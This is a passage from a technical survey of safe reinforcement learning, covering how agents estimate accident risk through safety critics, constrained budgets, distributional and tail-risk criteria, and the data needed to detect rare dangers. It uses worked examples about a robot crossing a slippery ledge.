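*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in humanoid robots. One-step updates carry information about danger back only one step at a time and build on estimates that are poor early in training. Monte Carlo targets avoid this bias, but they are noisy and require complete runs. As a compromise, the method draws a random number of steps for each update, uses the robot's experience over those steps, and bootstraps from the state where they end only some of the time. In the main setting, the random number averages 100 before it is capped.

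Their critic instead learns the worst value that a safety signal will take in the future. For balance, the signal depends on the height and tilt of the robot's body, and a positive value means a violation. The estimate describes how close the robot will come to a violation, or how bad the violation will be, rather than how probable it is. In simulation and on real robots, the method located the boundary between safe and unsafe states more accurately than the one-step version. The same mixture of observed steps and bootstrapping would also work for a 0/1 signal.

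### What discounting does to the estimate

An accident k steps ahead adds its probability times γ^k to the estimate, so discounting always underestimates the risk. The error is small on the ledge, where the discounted risk from state 0 is 0.00097 instead of 0.001, but it is large for accidents many steps away. With γ at 0.99, an accident that is certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimated risk of 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

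Discounting can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose that one policy leads to a certain accident after 200 steps, while another has a 20% chance of an accident on the next step and is safe after that. With γ at 0.99, the discounted risks are 0.13 and 0.20, so the critic rates the first policy as safer even though it always ends in an accident.

A discounted risk is still a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki interpret 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the run stops for some unrelated reason, so the discounted risk is the chance of an accident before that happens. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same interpretation for the opposite event, reaching a safe set. With γ at 0.99, the imagined stop comes after about 100 steps on average. That assumption may suit a robot whose jobs end at unpredictable times, but not one that has to work for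 a year.

Researchers discount anyway because it makes learning stable. Without discounting, the target for a parked robot's state is the current estimate for that state. If a neural network's initial estimate there is 0.3, experience in that state will never correct it. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.297, and repeated updates pull the estimate down to the correct value of 0. Geibel and Wysotzki also found that the policy can oscillate during training if the agent discounts reward but not risk. They suggest learning with the discounted risk while tracking the undiscounted risk to decide when ξ is too high. On their grid, this gave the same final policy as learning without a risk discount.

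Recovery RL discounts future risk much more heavily than a γ of 0.99 would. Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ between 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the task. For the surgical robot, they set γ to 0.55 and the recovery threshold to 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a discounted risk of 0.0503, just above the threshold, and one six steps ahead has a risk of 0.028. Even a perfect critic would therefore start the recovery no more than five steps before a collision that is certain to happen. The same calculation for the other tasks gives limits of two to eight steps.

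The thresholds aren't limits on the probability of an accident either. On the surgical robot, an estimate of 0.05 could mean a certain collision about five steps ahead or a 9% chance of one on the next step. The researchers tuned both the threshold and γ for the best ratio of successes to violations. When they raised γ too far, so many states had high estimates that the critic no longer separated safe states from unsafe ones. This is probably because a robot that is still exploring has a fair chance of eventually hitting something from almost anywhere.

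### Two ways to avoid the bias

One remedy is to estimate the risk over a fixed number of steps. Let q_h(s,a) be the probability of entering a bad state within the next h steps, with q_0 = 0. After each observed step, the target for q_h(s,a) is 1 if the next state s′ is bad and q_{h−1}(s′,a′) otherwise. Each estimate depends on one with a shorter horizon and never on itself, so the agent needs no discount. For the parked robot, the target for q_1 is 0. Once q_1 is correct, the agent can learn q_2 from it, and so on up to the longest horizon.

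Goodall and Belardinelli use this recursion in a model-free version of their shield, with the backup policy choosing a′. Updates from experience in effect replace the sweeps of value iteration. The agent has to learn a separate estimate for every horizon, so a 30-step shield needs 30 tables instead of one. Like a 30-step rollout, this shield misses dangers more than 30 steps away, whereas a discounted critic would include them at a reduced weight.

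A single network can estimate the probability of a bad state if it learns from labelled runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a method that collects simulated runs, labels each state by whether a violation followed within H steps, and trains a classifier to predict the probability of staying safe. It gives unsafe examples less weight when the violation was more steps away, because those labels are less reliable. This weighting brings back some of the bias. If violations follow 10% of visits to a state and those examples count half as much as safe ones, a standard classifier learns a risk of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%.

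The other remedy is to keep an unlimited horizon and stop discounting the time before the event. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) develops this idea, called eventual discounting, for tasks in which an agent must keep returning to a good state. Its example has two actions. Action A always succeeds and brings the agent back to a good state every two steps. Action B succeeds with some probability, such as 0.6, and then keeps the agent in a good state at every step. With γ at 0.99, ordinary discounting gives A a value of about 50 and B a value of 60, so the agent chooses B despite its 40% chance of failure. Eventual discounting applies the discount only at visits to a good state, not to the time between them. Both actions then have a value of 100 when they succeed, so A is better because it always succeeds.

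For a bad state that ends the run, the rule reduces to γ = 1. Goodall and Belardinelli train their backup policy this way, so that every violation counts the same however late it occurs. Setting γ = 1 removes the stability that discounting provided. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm then needs further conditions to converge, such as that every policy eventually ends the run. Otherwise somebody has to set the risk to zero in states like the parked robot's.

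An unlimited horizon also weakens the evidence. A fall proves that a run was unsafe, but even after 10,000 safe steps, the next one could be unsafe. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that fails only after a very long time can be practically indistinguishable from one that never fails. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a good answer from limited experience.

Because the signal is so rare, they also reuse each observed step. Their tasks add an automaton with known rules to the state, so the agent can work out where the same physical step would have led from any other state of the automaton. On the ledge, the automaton could count slips. If a slip is equally likely at every count, the robot's first slip also serves as an example of a slip from state 2, which would have been a fall. The estimate for state 2 rises to 0.5 before the robot has fallen. This requires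 the designer to supply a small piece of model, the rule that a third slip causes a fall. The reuse clearly sped up learning in four of their five experiments, all except a simplified driving task.

### What the critic does not store

A critic that has learned the correct 0.001 for state 0 does not store how the robot would fall. Suppose that on a second ledge slips are harmless, but a gust of wind blows the robot off at the first step with probability 0.001. The estimate at the start is the same on both ledges. A rail would help after the first slip on the first ledge, but on the second the robot would fall before it could use one, and an engineer who wants to reduce the risk needs to know this. The critic's estimates for later states offer some clues, but they don't show which state follows which. With a transition model, the engineer could list the paths to a fall and their probabilities.

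The estimate also applies to only one policy. Suppose that holding the rail halves the chance of the next slip, but the robot normally ignores it and has only sometimes tried it. For holding the rail in state 1, the critic learns a risk of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which assumes that the robot goes back to ignoring the rail afterwards. If the robot held it after every slip, the risk from state 1 would be 0.0025. The agent can't get the second figure by adjusting the first. It has to repeat the updates with the new policy's actions, starting with state 2, using either new experience or stored steps that include holding the rail in each state.

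A shield makes this harder, because the policy changes throughout training. The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the agent's behaviour, a mixture of the task policy and the recovery policy, so its estimates go out of date when either policy improves. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that such a critic can also cause unnecessary interventions, since it may reject an action that would be safe if the backup policy took over immediately after it. Their critic assumes that the backup policy does take over, so its estimates stay valid when the task policy changes, but not when the backup policy does.

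## Limiting expected cost, or learning the whole spread of returns

A safety critic estimates the probability of an accident, but much research on safe reinforcement learning instead studies how to limit expected cost or learn the distribution of returns. An agent can do either without a transition model.

### A budget on expected cost

To state the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in symbols, write J_R(π) for the average total reward under policy π, J_C(π) for the average total cost, and d for the budget. The task is to

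maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. It alternates between two steps:

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy as if the reward at each step were r − λc, where c is the cost.
2. Measure the average cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d]), where η is a step size.

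The penalty weight on cost rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. A model-free agent can learn one value function for reward and another for cost, or average the cost over recent runs.

Suppose that a fall on the short route costs 1 and earns no reward, so the short route averages a reward of 9.8 and a cost of 0.02, while the long route averages 7.8 and 0. Let the budget be 0.01 and η be 1,500. The agent starts on the short route, where it exceeds the budget by 0.01, so λ rises by 15 per round. After seven rounds λ is 105, which is above the 100 at which the two routes tie, so the agent switches to the long route. It is now under budget, so λ drops to 90 and the agent switches back, and it keeps alternating from then on. The cost averaged over these alternating rounds is exactly 0.01, but every second policy has twice the permitted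 risk, and an engineer who stops training on one of those policies will deploy it. A smaller η doesn't stop the switching. A policy that can choose between the routes at random could settle at the budget.

Sampling error adds to the problem. If the agent measures its cost over 100 crossings per round, the short route produces no falls in 13% of rounds. The penalty for falling then drops, even though the policy exceeds the cost limit. Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, argues that CMDP methods often break their limits because each update seeks the highest task performance. This pushes the policy towards the limit, where small errors in the cost estimate matter most. Feng's algorithm updates more cautiously when a violation is likely.

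CMDPs are nevertheless the usual setting for benchmarks, largely for practical reasons. The simulator only has to return one extra number per step, and almost any existing algorithm can learn a second value function from it. Experimenters can give every method the same budget and compare reward and cost. Runs can also continue after a violation, so a single run may provide dozens of cost signals, compared with one for estimating a reach probability. However, expected cost then no longer equals the probability of an accident.

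### When the budget limits the probability of an accident

If the cost is the undiscounted 0/1 signal that Geibel and Wysotzki used, where a cost of 1 ends the run, the budget is an upper limit on the probability of reaching an error state.

If runs continue after a violation, the expected cost can differ from the probability of a violation, as it did for the delivery robot that came too close to people. A policy with one violation in 10% of runs and a policy with ten violations in 1% of runs both have an expected cost of 0.1. They are equally bad for a gripper that wears a little with each violation, but the first is ten times as dangerous if a single violation can ruin the run.

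The budget can still limit the probability that a run contains a violation. If every violation has a cost of at least 1, this probability can't exceed the expected cost, so a budget of 0.1 means that at most 10% of runs contain a violation. A budget of 1 or more doesn't limit the probability at all. The bound holds only if costs aren't discounted. To limit the probability exactly, a designer can add a flag to the state that records whether a violation has occurred, and assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones.

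### Penalties as prices

If λ never changes, the Lagrangian method reduces to a fixed penalty in the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki objected that a designer who uses a penalty doesn't know how much risk remains. That risk can also change when the designer alters something unrelated to safety.

With a penalty of 150 for a fall, the short route is worth 9.8 − 0.02 × 150 = 6.8, so the agent takes the long route. If the owner doubles the reward for every delivery but leaves the penalty alone, the short route is worth 19.6 − 3 = 16.6 and the long route 15.6. The agent then goes back to the short route and falls on 2% of crossings. A penalty is weighed against the reward for deliveries, so the agent accepts more falls when deliveries become more valuable.

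A budget of 0.01 would still apply after the change. The penalty at which the routes tie would rise from 100 to 200, and the Lagrangian method would find the new value automatically. A fixed penalty is simpler to train with, and it makes sense when the harm has a monetary cost, such as a repair bill.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, where ordinary value learning estimates only the average. Let Z(s,a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. It has the same distribution as

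R + γZ(S′,A′)

where R is the reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the policy's action there. An agent with a model can mix the distributions for the possible next states according to their probabilities, then discount the result and add the reward. A model-free agent uses the next states it observes, as a safety critic does.

The exact distribution is usually too large to store, because the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023, *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*). Researchers therefore use approximations, mostly of two types.

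A **categorical** method fixes a grid of returns, such as −100, −90 and so on up to 10, and learns a probability for each. After a step, the agent takes the grid for the next state, discounts every return on it and adds the reward. If a shifted return lands between two grid points, the agent splits that return's probability between them. It then moves its probabilities for the state it left part of the way towards the result. The designer has to know the range of returns in advance.

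A **quantile** method fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It stores N numbers z₁ to z_N, each with probability 1/N. The number z_i should settle at the return that a fraction τ_i = (2i − 1)/2N of runs fall below. After a step, the agent draws a target y = r + γz′, where z′ is one of the numbers stored for the next state, and updates every z_i:

- If y is above z_i, raise z_i by ητ_i.
- If y is below z_i, lower z_i by η(1 − τ_i).

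For τ_i = 0.1, a downward step is nine times as large as an upward one, so the steps balance when one target in ten is below z_i.

This approximation can miss a rare danger entirely. With ten quantiles, the lowest one has τ = 0.05. Only 2% of crossings on the short route end in a fall, so all ten estimates settle near 10 and the learned distribution contains no falls. With 50 quantiles, the lowest settles at −100, and its weight of 1/50 matches the 2% chance of a fall. In general, N quantiles can miss an accident with a probability below 1/(2N), so the agent would need more than 500 to register the 0.001 chance of a fall from the start of the ledge.

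Marthe and colleagues bound the error when an agent computes the distribution of returns from a known model. Over H steps, the average gap between the true and approximate quantiles is at most HΔ/(2N), where Δ is the range of possible returns and N is the number of quantiles. For the short route with ten quantiles, the bound is 5.5 and the actual gap is 2.2. In their test on a 70-step chain with 1,000 quantiles, the bound was about twice the actual error.

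### Reading off the probability of a bad outcome

Every fall on the short route has a return of −100 and every safe crossing has a return of 10, so the probability of a negative return is the probability of a fall. This works only if bad runs have returns that good runs never have.

Suppose that a delivery earns 10, minus 1 for each minute it is late, and that the robot loses 5 if it bumps into someone. A return of 5 could mean a safe delivery five minutes late or a punctual one with a collision. The distribution shows how common a return of 5 is but doesn't distinguish the two cases. Discounting can also make safe and unsafe runs hard to tell apart, by shrinking the penalty for a fall near the end of a run until the return is close to that of a safe one.

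The agent can instead learn the distribution of a separate cost signal. For a 0/1 signal that ends the run, this gives no more information than a safety critic, because the average is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. Learning the distribution is more useful when costs can repeat. In the earlier example, where both policies have an expected cost of 0.1, the distributions would show that one policy has no violations in 90% of runs and the other has none in 99%.

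### The average of the worst runs

The tail average depends on more of the distribution than its mean. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a standard formula for the average return X over the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of (z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α)

Here z is a cut-off, and the expected value is the average shortfall below it. For the worst 5% of runs on the short route, the best cut-off is 10. A fall returns 110 less than that and happens on 2% of crossings, so the average shortfall is 0.02 × 110 = 2.2. The formula gives 10 − 2.2/0.05 = −34, which matches the direct calculation. The corresponding figure for the long route is 7.8.

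The shortfall is an expected value, so for a fixed cut-off, a model-free agent can learn it in the usual way, without learning the whole distribution of returns.

Dividing by α magnifies errors. An agent with ten quantiles, whose distribution omits the falls, would calculate a tail average of 10 for the short route. The gap of 2.2 in the distribution becomes an error of 44 in the tail average, 20 times as large. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in a tail average is at most 1/α times the gap.

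Variance is another way to summarise the spread. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, describe a model-free method that learns the average return V and the average squared return U, then calculates the variance as U − V². The short route has V = 7.8 and U = 298, so its variance is about 237, compared with 0 for the long route. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh also use a Lagrangian penalty to maximise the average return under a limit on variance. The drawback is that variance counts unusually good runs as risk too.

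### Why tail averages resist step-by-step calculation

An agent can calculate an average return one step at a time because an average of averages is still an average, but tail averages don't combine this way.

Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. In the left room, it always receives 100. In the right room, it can take a guaranteed 1 or gamble on an equal chance of 0 or 20. The agent wants the highest average over the worst half of its runs. If it considers the right room alone, the guaranteed 1 is better, because the worst half of the gambles return 0. But over the whole problem, the worst half of its runs are the ones that enter the right room. The gamble averages 10 across those runs, so it is the better choice. The best action in the right room therefore depends on what happens in the left one.

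Marthe and colleagues prove how general this problem is. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the end and choosing the best action in each state. This works only if the ranking of two options doesn't reverse when both are mixed with the same third possibility, or when the same amount is added to both. In problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous criteria that pass both tests are the average and exponential utilities, along with any that rank policies the same way as one of these. The tail average fails the mixing test, as in the example of the two rooms. Learning the whole distribution doesn't help, because the result holds even when the agent can use the exact distribution at every step.

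A popular workaround adds the current risk level to the state. At each step, it considers every way to divide the worst runs among the next states, lets the agent choose its best action for each division, and takes the lowest result. Hau and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer, however finely the designer divides the risk levels. In their example, the aim is again to maximize the average return over the worst half of runs. Half of the runs start in a state that always gives a return of 10. The other half start in a state where the agent can accept a certain return of 0 or gamble on a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100.

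| Policy | Possible returns | Average over the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −50 (20%), 10 (50%), 100 (30%) | −14 |
| Take 0 | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 0 |

No policy does better than 0, but the procedure gives 4 because it in effect lets the agent see how the worst runs are divided before it chooses an action. A real agent has to fix its policy first, and the policy then determines which runs are worst. Several published algorithms relied on this procedure, and Hau and colleagues list vehicle motion planning among the affected applications. The procedure still correctly calculates the tail average of a fixed policy.

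These limits on step-by-step optimisation apply even if the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, and they affect model-based and model-free methods equally. They don't apply to reach probability or expected cost, because both are expected values.

### Ways around the problem

One solution is to add the total reward so far to the state. For a fixed cut-off z, the agent receives a single payoff at the end of the run, equal to the negative of the total's shortfall below z, and maximises its average in the ordinary way. It repeats this for different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the highest tail average. In the two-room problem, a cut-off of 20 gives a payoff of −19 for the certain 1 and an average of −10 for the gamble, so the agent correctly gambles. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect this method. However, the method requires a lot of computation,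 because the total can take any value and each state needs a separate copy for every possible total.

A designer can also replace the tail average with **entropic risk**, the exponential criterion that passes both of Marthe and colleagues' tests:

ρ(X) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)]

With β above 0, bad returns get exponentially more weight. For the short route, ρ is 6.1 at β = 0.01 and −61 at β = 0.1, while for the long route it is 7.8 at both. Exponentials turn sums into products, since e^(−β(r+X)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βX), so the agent can work backwards one step at a time. Marthe and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that does this without a model. Discounting makes the method less convenient because it requires a different β at each step.

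Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, give two interpretations of entropic risk. For small β, it is roughly the average return minus β/2 times the variance. It is also the lowest average return across alternative worlds, after adding a term that grows with how much each world differs from the real one, which suggests that the resulting policy should cope better if conditions change. Noorani et al. trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. An ordinary agent did much worse on unfamiliar lengths, while the risk-sensitive agent was more robust. However, β is hard to set because no value corresponds to a fixed limit on the probability of an accident.

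A third option changes the objective by applying the risk measure at every step to the value of what comes next. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study this recursive form, which restores step-by-step calculation but can be far more cautious. Suppose a fall from the ledge returns −100 and any other run returns 0. The chance of a slip in state 2 is 10%, so the worst 5% of next steps are all slips, and the recursive tail average is −100. It is also −100 in states 1 and 0, by the same reasoning. The agent therefore treats a fall from state 0 as certain, although its probability is 0.001. The 5% tail average from state 0 is −2 when it is applied once to the whole run.

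Many practical algorithms use tail averages in step-by-step updates, even though Marthe and colleagues' theorem means that such algorithms can't guarantee the best tail average. Marthe and colleagues note that in some experiments these algorithms learned faster and reached better average returns.

### The data these criteria need

Criteria that focus on bad outcomes usually take more data to estimate. To estimate the average return of the short route with a standard error of 1, the agent needs about 240 crossings, but it needs about 95,000 to estimate the 5% tail average with the same standard error. An error in the estimated probability of a fall has 20 times as much effect on the tail average as on the average return, and reducing an error by a factor of 20 takes 400 times as much data.

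Theorists also study how the amount of data needed grows in the hardest problems. They usually let the agent query a simulator in any state, so it does not have to reach that state first. For the recursive tail average over a worst fraction τ, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives a minimum that grows as 1/τ when τ is small. Mortensen and Talebi claim a minimum that grows as 1/τ², so moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% would take 25 times as much data instead of 5 times. The 1/τ rate seems right for a danger one step away. The tail average depends on the exact probability of the bad outcome only while that probability is below τ, and the estimated frequency of such a rare outcome varies less between samples, which cancels one factor of 1/τ.

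Recursive entropic risk can require much more data. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that a simple model-based method matches this growth. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential factor is e^(β/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, that is about 150 for β = 0.05 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. The lower bound applies to every algorithm, including model-free ones.

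At the extreme, a designer might want to maximise the worst possible return, however unlikely. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of this return from any fixed amount of data. If a route has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall, the agent has about a 90% chance of crossing it 10,000 times without falling. Its record would then be identical to that of a safe route, although the worst possible return is −100 on the risky route and 10 on the safe one.

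## How much experience a rare danger requires

A robot that starts a run on the ledge falls with probability 0.001. The chance that 1,000 runs contain no fall is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so an engineer learns little from a clean record of that length. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a fall the risk could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. If it were higher, more than 95% of records of n runs would contain a fall. For 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.003, three times the true risk. The robot would need about three million runs without a fall to show in this way that a risk is below one in a million.

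Even a record that contains some falls gives only a rough estimate of the risk. The estimate's relative error, meaning its standard error divided by the risk, is about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of falls in the record. If the robot falls once in 1,000 runs on average, a record of 1,000 runs gives a relative error of 100%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 runs, with about 100 falls.

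### What a table of counts adds

It may seem that a model should do better, because slips are common even though falls are rare. In a typical 1,000 runs, the robot slips 100 times from state 0, 10 times from state 1 and once from state 2. The model's reach probability is the product of the three observed slip rates:

(100/1000) × (10/100) × (1/10) = 1/1000

The middle numbers cancel because each slip from state 0 is a visit to state 1 and each slip from state 1 is a visit to state 2. Whatever the counts are, this leaves the number of falls divided by the number of runs, so on this ledge a model built from separate counts has exactly the same error as counting falls.

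The model-based estimate is more accurate if the robot knows that the slip probability is the same in all three states, perhaps because it depends only on the ice. The robot can then use all 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 steps to estimate a single number. The standard error is 0.009, or 9% of the true value of 0.1. The risk is the cube of that number, so its relative error is three times as large, about 27%. Counting falls would take about 13,700 runs to match that accuracy.

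The advantage grows with the number of slips that a fall requires. If a fall took six slips in a row, the risk would be one in a million, and 1,000 runs would almost never contain a fall. We could still estimate the risk to within roughly 54% from the shared slip rate.

A safety critic's ordinary update can't use the knowledge that the three states have the same slip probability, because their risks differ. Voloshin and colleagues' method of reusing each slip at every count gets the same benefit. Either way, if the robot slips more easily once it is off balance, more data won't correct the estimate.

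### Routes that meet

A model also needs less experience to estimate a risk when many routes lead to the same dangerous state. Suppose ten ledges have separate first and second steps but share the last one, a loose stone, and the robot makes 1,000 runs on each. A single ledge's record contains about ten arrivals at the stone and one fall, while the ten records together contain about 100 arrivals and ten falls. To estimate the risk of one ledge, a model multiplies that ledge's own rate of arrival by the fall rate from all ten, (10/1000) × (10/100). The relative error is about 43%, compared with 100% for counting the falls on that ledge alone.

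A model-free agent can make the same gain if it stores its experience. When the robot used each step once and then discarded it, the first fall took many further runs to affect the estimate for state 0. An agent that keeps its steps can instead replay the whole record until its estimates stop changing. Each estimate then satisfies

V̂(s) = average of [r + V̂(s′)] over all recorded steps from s

where r is 1 if the step ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, and V̂ is 0 once the run has ended. If 10% of the recorded steps from s led to a particular next state, that state's estimate has a weight of 0.1 in the average. These weights are the transition probabilities that a model-based agent would get by counting, so both agents are solving the same equations.

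The counted probabilities are also the maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the observed record most probable. Temporal-difference learning (the bootstrapped update) therefore converges to this model's answer when it uses a table of states, a fixed policy and the same data. The agent never calculates a transition probability, but its stored steps contain all the information in a table of counts.

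Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much this pooling helps. They assume independent runs through a finite set of states, all of which appear in the data. As the number of runs grows, the squared error of replayed temporal-difference learning, divided by that of the Monte Carlo method, approaches a fixed number. For a starting state s, they calculate it as follows:

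1. For each state s′ that can follow s, find the share of all visits to s′ that came after a visit to s.
2. Average these shares, giving more weight to states that the agent often visits after s and to states where the next step is especially uncertain.

For one of the ten ledges, the share is 1 for the ledge's own states and 0.1 for the stone. The stone has about 90% of the weight because most of the uncertainty about a fall arises there, so the weighted average share is 0.19. Replay is therefore as accurate as Monte Carlo with about five times as many runs. With a single ledge, every share is 1 and replay is no more accurate than Monte Carlo, which agrees with the cancellation in the count model. Murphy attributes the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates to the many random steps in each run, but bootstrapping removes some of that variance only if other runs provide extra data about the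 later steps.

Cheikhi and Russo describe an online shop that tests 100 page designs, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Monte Carlo needs enough sales from each design, whereas temporal-difference learning estimates the checkout's success rate from all customers at once. In a simulation with 120 steps and five states at each step, temporal-difference learning's squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's after 2,000 runs.

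The squared error was up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. This is useful to an agent that only has to choose the less risky of two actions. If both lead to the loose stone, an error in the stone's estimated risk shifts the estimates for both actions in the same direction and doesn't change their order.

The gain depends on how the agent describes its state. If its state at the stone includes which ledge it came from, the ten records no longer merge and the advantage disappears. If the state leaves this out and the ledge affects the last step, the estimate is biased. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an agent that learns its own state description should balance the benefit of merging records against the risk of bias.

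### Rare events that develop through ordinary steps

The amount of data needed may also grow as the event becomes rarer. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies this growth for relative error, because an error of 0.001 makes an estimate useless if the true risk is also 0.001. Monte Carlo often needs a number of runs inversely proportional to the risk.

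Researchers have compared replaying the data with least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which solves the equations for the estimates directly. When the states are stored in a table, LSTD builds those equations from the observed transition frequencies. Researchers class LSTD as a temporal-difference method, but in this form it is hard to tell apart from fitting a model.

The test problem is a line of n states in which the system either stays put or moves to a neighbouring state. It tends to linger at the two ends and in the middle, so it rarely travels between them. From a state next to one end, the chance of reaching the other end first shrinks exponentially as the line gets longer. Yet each move to a neighbouring state has a probability of at least 0.13 from any state between the ends. Monte Carlo's squared relative error grew exponentially with n, while LSTD's grew more slowly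 than n³ in tests with 20, 40 and 80 states. At that rate, LSTD needs at most eight times as much data for the same accuracy when the line doubles in length.

Cheng and Weare prove that LSTD's squared relative error grows no faster than n³ under three assumptions:

- The recorded data start from every state reasonably often, with no state's share far below an equal one.
- The system can get from any state to any other through steps whose probabilities stay above a fixed minimum as n grows.
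- Long jumps are very improbable.

In the ledge example, the accuracy of the risk estimate depends on where the runs start. A thousand runs from state 0 include only about ten steps from state 2, and most of the error comes from having so few. If an engineer could instead place the robot in each state 370 times and observe one step each time, the same total of 1,110 steps would give the risk to within 27%. This would not require the slip probability to be the same in every state.

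In Cheng and Weare's tests, LSTD lost its advantage when the data started from the states where the system naturally spends its time. The error then grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate. An agent that records only its normal operation is likely to have such data. A simulator that can start in any state helps, as do deliberately caused accidents like those used to train the critic in Recovery RL.

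The assumption about ordinary steps excludes dangers that strike all at once. On the ledge where the danger is a gust of wind, there are no intermediate states to learn from, so a model, replay and LSTD all estimate the risk by counting falls.

The segments of experience between one estimate and the next can be longer than a single step. In a slower version of the test with 40 states, where the system usually stayed in the same state, LSTD was most accurate when it bootstrapped after about 30 steps. Bootstrapping can use incomplete runs, which is important here because a complete run can be exponentially long.

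The n³ rate doesn't extend to every temporal-difference method. Cheng and Weare expect the online version, which updates after each new step, to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. They leave methods that don't use a table, such as neural networks, to future work.

### Why no record is long enough for "ever"

An engineer may want a guarantee as well as a small average error. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, an estimate made from a finite number of samples is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed number of steps, such guarantees are possible without special knowledge of the transition probabilities, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's visit-count theorem. A PAC guarantee for the probability of ever reaching a bad state requires such knowledge.

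Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give the example of an agent that should stay in its current state forever. Action a always keeps it there. Action b moves it out with a small probability p and otherwise keeps it there. The chance of ever leaving is 0 if the agent always chooses a, and 1 if it always chooses b, however small p is.

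No fixed amount of data is enough, as with the worst possible return. This is because if p is small enough, the record of action b will probably look exactly like that of action a.

Limiting the number of steps removes the problem. If p is one in ten million, the risk from b over the next 1,000 steps is at most 0.0001, so mistaking b for a makes little difference. Discounting has a similar effect. In both cases a small change in the transition probabilities causes only a small change in the value, so the required number of samples doesn't depend on how small p is.

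The usual remedy requires a known lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01, an agent that tries an action 459 times has less than a 1% chance of missing any particular possible outcome. If it has tried all the relevant actions that many times and never left a group of states, it can conclude with high confidence that those actions will keep it there. Engineers may know the bound for a communication protocol, whose random choices are part of the design, or for a chemical process. Such a bound would be harder to justify for a robot outdoors.

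### Guarantees with and without a model

Given p_min, a model-free algorithm can guarantee its estimate of the reach probability. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites and corrects their 2014 original, describes one based on delayed Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that waits for many samples before each update. For each state and action, the algorithm stores a fixed number of values, including an upper and a lower bound on the reach probability, however many next states are possible.

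After each step, the algorithm adds the next state's current bounds to running totals. Once it has enough samples for the averages to be reliable, it uses those averages to update the stored bounds. The theory sets the number of samples in advance, large enough to make errors unlikely across all the updates.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* describes a model-based alternative from 2019 that counts transitions. For each one, it calculates a probability that is very likely to be too low:

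lower estimate = max(0, observed share − c), where c = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. The lower estimates add up to less than 1. The algorithm counts all the missing probability as leading to the bad state to get an upper bound on the reach probability, and counts none of it that way to get a lower bound.

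Suppose an action leads to a bad state half the time and to a safe end otherwise, and that in five tries the agent has seen one bad outcome and four safe ones. With δ at 0.1, c is 0.48, so the probability of the safe end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the risk falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 tries, the algorithm can give an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The 2014 algorithm would need more than a billion steps here before it could attempt an update.

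The table shows results for five of the 16 benchmarks in the 2019 paper. The middle columns give the width of the model-based algorithm's interval after 30 minutes. A width of 1 means the algorithm learned nothing useful.

| Benchmark | States | Width, with only p_min known | Width, with the number of next states also known | Steps before the model-free algorithm's first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
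| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.00945 | 10^338 |
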